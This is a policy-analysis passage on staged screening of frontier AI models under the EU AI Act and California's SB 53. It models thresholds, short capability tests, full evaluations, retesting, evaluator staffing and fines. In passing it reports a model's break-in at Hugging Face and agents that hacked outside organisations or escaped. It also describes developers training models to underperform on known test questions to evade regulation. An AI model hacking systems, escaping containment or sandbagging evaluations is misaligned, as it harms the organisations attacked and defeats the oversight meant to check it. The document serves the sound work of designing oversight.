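
1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that a model will cross it.
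2. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission may designate a model that nobody notified, or one below the compute line. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists.
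5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

The European Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act together when it designates a model below the threshold, so no single number is decisive. If a developer is secretive, officials can judge training compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the run. The criteria also include the kinds of input and output a model can handle.

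The rebuttal is an unusual second test because only the developer can request it, the developer supplies the evidence, and the model stays flagged unless the argument succeeds. That default protects sensitivity, because an overworked Commission leaves harmless models in the category instead of letting dangerous ones out. But developers plan big runs well ahead, so the notification, which must include the arguments, can fall due before training starts. Read literally, Article 52 can require a company to prove that a model is harmless before it has been trained.

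In the example cohort, the looser cut-off, which flags 19 hazardous models and 147 harmless ones, can stand in for the European threshold. If the developers of 70 harmless models and one hazardous model rebut successfully, the positive predictive value rises from 11% to 19%, while sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. If the Commission then designates the one hazardous model below the cut-off, sensitivity returns to 95%.

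The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the office. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

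There seems to be no public report yet of a successful rebuttal, a designation or the list of models. Until the list appears, outsiders can't count the flags the Commission has overturned or the models it has added.

The Commission could make official tests routine. Cornelißen explains that Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or have someone else do so, and Article 93 lets it restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refuses access or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not have to use these powers. Developers in the category must evaluate their own models, but a model could stay above 10^25 FLOP for years without an official test.

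### California after a positive

In California, a positive result triggers duties under SB 53 that the Legislative Analyst's Office describes as focused largely on public reporting. The developer handles the second stage itself, choosing the tests and reporting on them. It must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours if a serious incident poses an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

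The yearly outside audits that legislators removed from the bill wouldn't have filled the gap. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety protocols. A company can follow a weak protocol perfectly, so an auditor could approve the company without learning whether its model was dangerous.

California's November 2026 review would add an official second test. The governor proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for containing their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. These proposals are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation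 when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The announcement refers to "powerful AI models" in one place and to all AI companies in another, so it is unclear who would have to take the test. Requiring independent testing of every model would remove the first stage. The second test used earlier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If all 1,000 models in the example cohort take it, it finds 18 of the 20 hazardous ones and wrongly flags 98. If only the 166 models above the looser cut-off take it, it finds 17.1 and wrongly flags 14.7. Testing every model would therefore take 834 more tests to find about one more hazardous model.

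### Signs that become available at different times

California's earlier advice gives a better idea of how to combine the stages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible thresholds into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as headcount or revenue
- the cost of making the model, including its training compute
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws
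- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it

The report recommends that legislators choose a threshold that matches their aim. A law meant to spare start-ups should base it on the size of the business, and a law meant to prevent misuse should base it on what the model can do. The report advises against using training compute alone and recommends that any law using it treat it as a cheap initial filter for deciding who deserves more scrutiny. Test results and observed impact are more direct measures of the danger, but the report considers neither ready, because people still disagree about which evaluations to trust and developers of open models may not know who uses their models.

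The order of the stages is partly fixed, because compute is the only measure of the model itself that is available before training. A law triggered only by a user count, which becomes available a year later, can't require the developer to take care over the training data.

The report also recommends that laws let officials change the measure a threshold uses, as well as its number. SB 53's yearly review of definitions partly meets this recommendation.

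### A staged design

A design based on the medical lessons would begin with a low compute threshold, because later tests can't catch a model that the threshold excludes. The duties at that threshold should be light. The developer would notify the regulator, report its compute total, keep the unfinished model contained and make it available for testing. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be low enough for now. The American one would have to be lowered, and regulators would need to revise both regularly as training gets cheaper.

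Every notified model would then take a short capability test made up of automated tasks, unseen by the developer, in fields such as biology and hacking. A model that showed more than a set amount of dangerous ability would fail and go on to a full evaluation, in which experts would spend weeks trying to establish what it can do. Only a bad result there would lead to expensive duties or a delay in release.

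The next table applies this to the example cohort, assuming that the full evaluation has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity and that the tests' errors are independent. Both assumptions are generous.

| Design | Short tests | Full evaluations | Hazardous models confirmed | Harmless models wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict line, then full evaluation | 0 | 65 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| Looser line, short test (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity), full evaluation | 166 | 32 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
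| Looser line, short test (97% sensitivity, 70% specificity), full evaluation | 166 | 63 | 17.5 | 0.9 |

Adding the short test halves the number of full evaluations and confirms one more hazardous model than the strict line does. The last row uses a stricter pass mark on the short test, so more models fail it. This takes about as many full evaluations as the strict line and confirms 2.3 more hazardous models. If evaluators have the time, the stricter pass mark is the better choice, for the same reason that a stool test should be set to send too many people for a colonoscopy rather than too few.

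The order also reserves the severe measures for the stage where the evidence is strongest. In the earlier illustration, halting a model for several months was worthwhile only if the model had at least a 56% chance of being hazardous. A compute flag alone never comes close to that probability. After all the stages in the table, at least 94% of the remaining flags are correct. That figure will be lower if the tests tend to err on the same models, but evaluators would still know much more about each model than its size.

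A pass should not be permanent, because an ability that evaluators missed may turn up later as developers add tools and further training and users find better ways to prompt the model. The regulator could require a new short test after any major update and at least once a year. The yearly test avoids some arguments about what counts as major. The regulator could retest a model that narrowly passed sooner, much as English women with HPV but normal cells were tested again after 12 months.

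Models below the compute threshold need another route into screening, such as a short test that the regulator could order after reports from users, employees or victims. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels the EU has opened for such reports: a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI developers, a complaint tool for the public, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The 60-member Scientific Panel could also issue a formal alert in response to a worrying report.

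SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but its incident reports cover only frontier models, so a hazardous model below the compute threshold would not appear in them. A useful incident register would cover models of any size, just as the Dutch cancer registry covers people who tested negative.

Compliance with reporting rules is also poor. *The California Report* notes low rates of reporting even where reports are compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with some legal protection for those who report. It also recommends starting with a narrow definition of an incident and reviewing it often, because a broad one can bury the serious reports. California started with a narrow definition, and now wants to widen it because the Hugging Face break-in fell outside it. This is roughly the process the report recommended,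 though it took a real break-in to expose the gap.

### Who would run each stage

| Stage | Models | Who runs it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | All above the low compute line | The developer reports and the regulator checks | A small registry, and access to records from cloud providers |
| Short test | All notified models, and again after updates | A government laboratory or an approved outside tester | Secret automated tests, and staff to keep replacing them |
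| Full evaluation | Those that fail the short test | Specialists with no stake in the developer | Weeks of work, deep access to the model, and experts in biology and security |
| Reports | Any model | An incident office | Investigators who can order a short test |

Retesting takes up a surprising amount of the work. In the second row of the earlier table, 166 models take the short test and 32 go on to full evaluation. Suppose each model that comes through has two major updates a year. The total rises to about 465 short tests and 64 full evaluations, because about a tenth of the harmless models fail each time. If a short test takes two person-weeks, a full evaluation takes forty, and an evaluator works 45 weeks a year, the programme needs:

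(465 × 2 + 64 × 40) ÷ 45 ≈ 78 evaluators

Evaluators could reduce this by reusing earlier work and examining only what an update had changed.

The AI Office's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to the *New York Times* figures in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and they have other work to do. But the example has 166 models, about five times the 33 that Epoch AI had counted above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by mid-2025. The same calculation for 33 models gives about 16 evaluators. The number of models has grown since then, but Europe could still afford the staff.

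Good methods are scarcer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal proposal, points out that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and predicts that building them will take years. METR's reviewers had trouble reaching a verdict on Anthropic's models, so the 95% and 98% figures assumed for a full evaluation are aspirational.

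Some of the capacity for two-stage screening is already being built. California recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues) also concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. In Europe, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) assembled a pool of experts who wrote six reports on how to classify models. It would be sensible to introduce each stage as the capacity for it appears, starting with notification, which needs hardly any.

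### Testing models below the line

A regulator could also test a small random sample of the models that no rule has flagged, though this is a very poor way to catch dangerous ones. The strict cut-off in the example cohort leaves 935 models unflagged, 4 of them hazardous. If evaluators test a random tenth of these (94 models) with a perfect test, they will find 0.4 hazardous models on average and have a 65% chance of finding none.

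It isn't very reassuring either. A simple formula called the rule of three gives the limit on what a clean sample can prove. If a share p of the unflagged models is hazardous, the chance that n random tests find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n clean tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the share of hazardous models is below 3 ÷ n. With 94 clean tests the limit is 3.2%, so there could still be nearly 30 hazardous models among the 935. To show that the share is below 0.5%, the regulator needs about 600 clean tests (3 ÷ 0.005).

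The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. Here evaluators would be testing a large part of a population of 935 models, so about 420 clean tests would be enough to show that the hazardous share was below 0.5%, or at most 4 models. With 16 hazardous models found above the line, the regulator would have shown only that sensitivity was at least 80%. To be 95% confident that no hazardous model remained, it would have to test about 890 of the 935.

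The regulator probably wouldn't get a clean sample. The true share in the cohort is 4 in 935, or 0.43%, so the claim that it is below 0.5% is correct. But a random sample of 600 would include at least one hazardous model more than 98% of the time. The rule of three works well when the hazardous share is far below the limit a regulator wants to prove, and badly when it is just below.

A test that catches 90% of hazardous models needs about 667 clean results, compared with 600 for a perfect test. If it also wrongly fails 10% of harmless models, around 60 models in a sample of 600 would need a full evaluation before anyone could call the sample clean.

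Targeted sampling finds far more of the missed hazardous models than random sampling does. Testing all 101 models between the two cut-offs finds 3 of the 4, while 101 random tests would find 0.43 on average, about a seventh as many. Regulators could also target models distilled from a frontier model, models with surprising benchmark scores, or models whistleblowers have mentioned.

However, targeted testing finds only the hazards that someone has thought to look for. The fourth miss could be anywhere among the other 834 models, just as half of the Dutch interval cancers were in people with no measurable blood. A regulator should therefore use most of its tests on the models it suspects and test a smaller random sample of the rest to estimate how many hazardous models the threshold misses.

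Regulators also have to know which models exist. A low notification threshold gives them a list of the models just below any higher threshold. For smaller models, they would have to compile a list from hosting sites and cloud providers. The AI Office may have begun this work in Europe with its requests to more than 30 companies, most of which it does not usually deal with, though asking a company questions is a much weaker check than testing its model.

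### Blind spots, evasion and early harm

Compute and capability tests may miss the same models. Suppose 2 of the 20 hazardous models in the cohort are specialised biological tools, too small to reach the compute threshold and incompatible with a test written for chatbots. The two tests can then catch at most 18 of the 20, a sensitivity of 90%, however well they work on the other models. The biological tools need a separate entry rule, such as the lower compute threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, and a test suited to what they do. Reports from users and employees also help, because a laboratory worker can report something alarming without knowing the model's compute.

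The tests may also raise false alarms on the same models. To limit this, the short test should measure performance on specific dangerous tasks instead of general ability, even though it will then miss some hazards nobody has anticipated.

A more serious difference from medicine is that developers may try to change their test results. A company can keep a training run just below the threshold, train a model to do badly on known questions, or decide that the law doesn't apply to it. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were exempt or breaking the law. Europe and California both rely on developers to count their own compute, so their rules have the same weakness unless officials check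 the counts.

Random tests can deter developers from hiding models, but only if the fine is large enough. Suppose a developer saves $4 million by hiding a model that should have had an outside audit, and the regulator tests one in ten unflagged models. The fine must exceed $40 million to outweigh the saving. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation gives an expected cost of $100,000. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine gives an expected cost of €1.5 million, which is also too low. A 3% fine is large enough only for companies with turnover above about €1.3 billion, so it might deter the leading developers but not a small one.

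Fines also can't be applied to a company that really does stay below the threshold, because it has broken no rule. For these companies, the regulator has to rely on a low threshold, targeted tests and the power to designate. Keeping the exact rule for targeted tests secret helps, because developers can plan around a published number much more easily than around the possibility that an official will ask to see the model.

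The most difficult objection is that a model can do harm before it has passed the second test, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. European law is weak on this point. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, found it unclear whether the AI Act covered the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was similarly unclear whether the law covers models that escape.

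OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in but not, for example, an unreleased model that helps an employee design a pathogen. California's November recommendations are broader, since they call for testing at every stage and for verified containment.

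Hospitals isolate a patient with a suspected infection while they wait for laboratory results, because a day of isolation does much less harm than an outbreak. The same reasoning favours requiring containment for every model above the compute threshold. From the time a developer notifies the regulator of a planned run, it should have to keep the model off the open internet, protect its weights and monitor what it does. These precautions are much less burdensome than a halt, so they are worthwhile even though most models above the threshold are harmless. They also have to work during the evaluation, when someone is deliberately encouraging the model to attack things.
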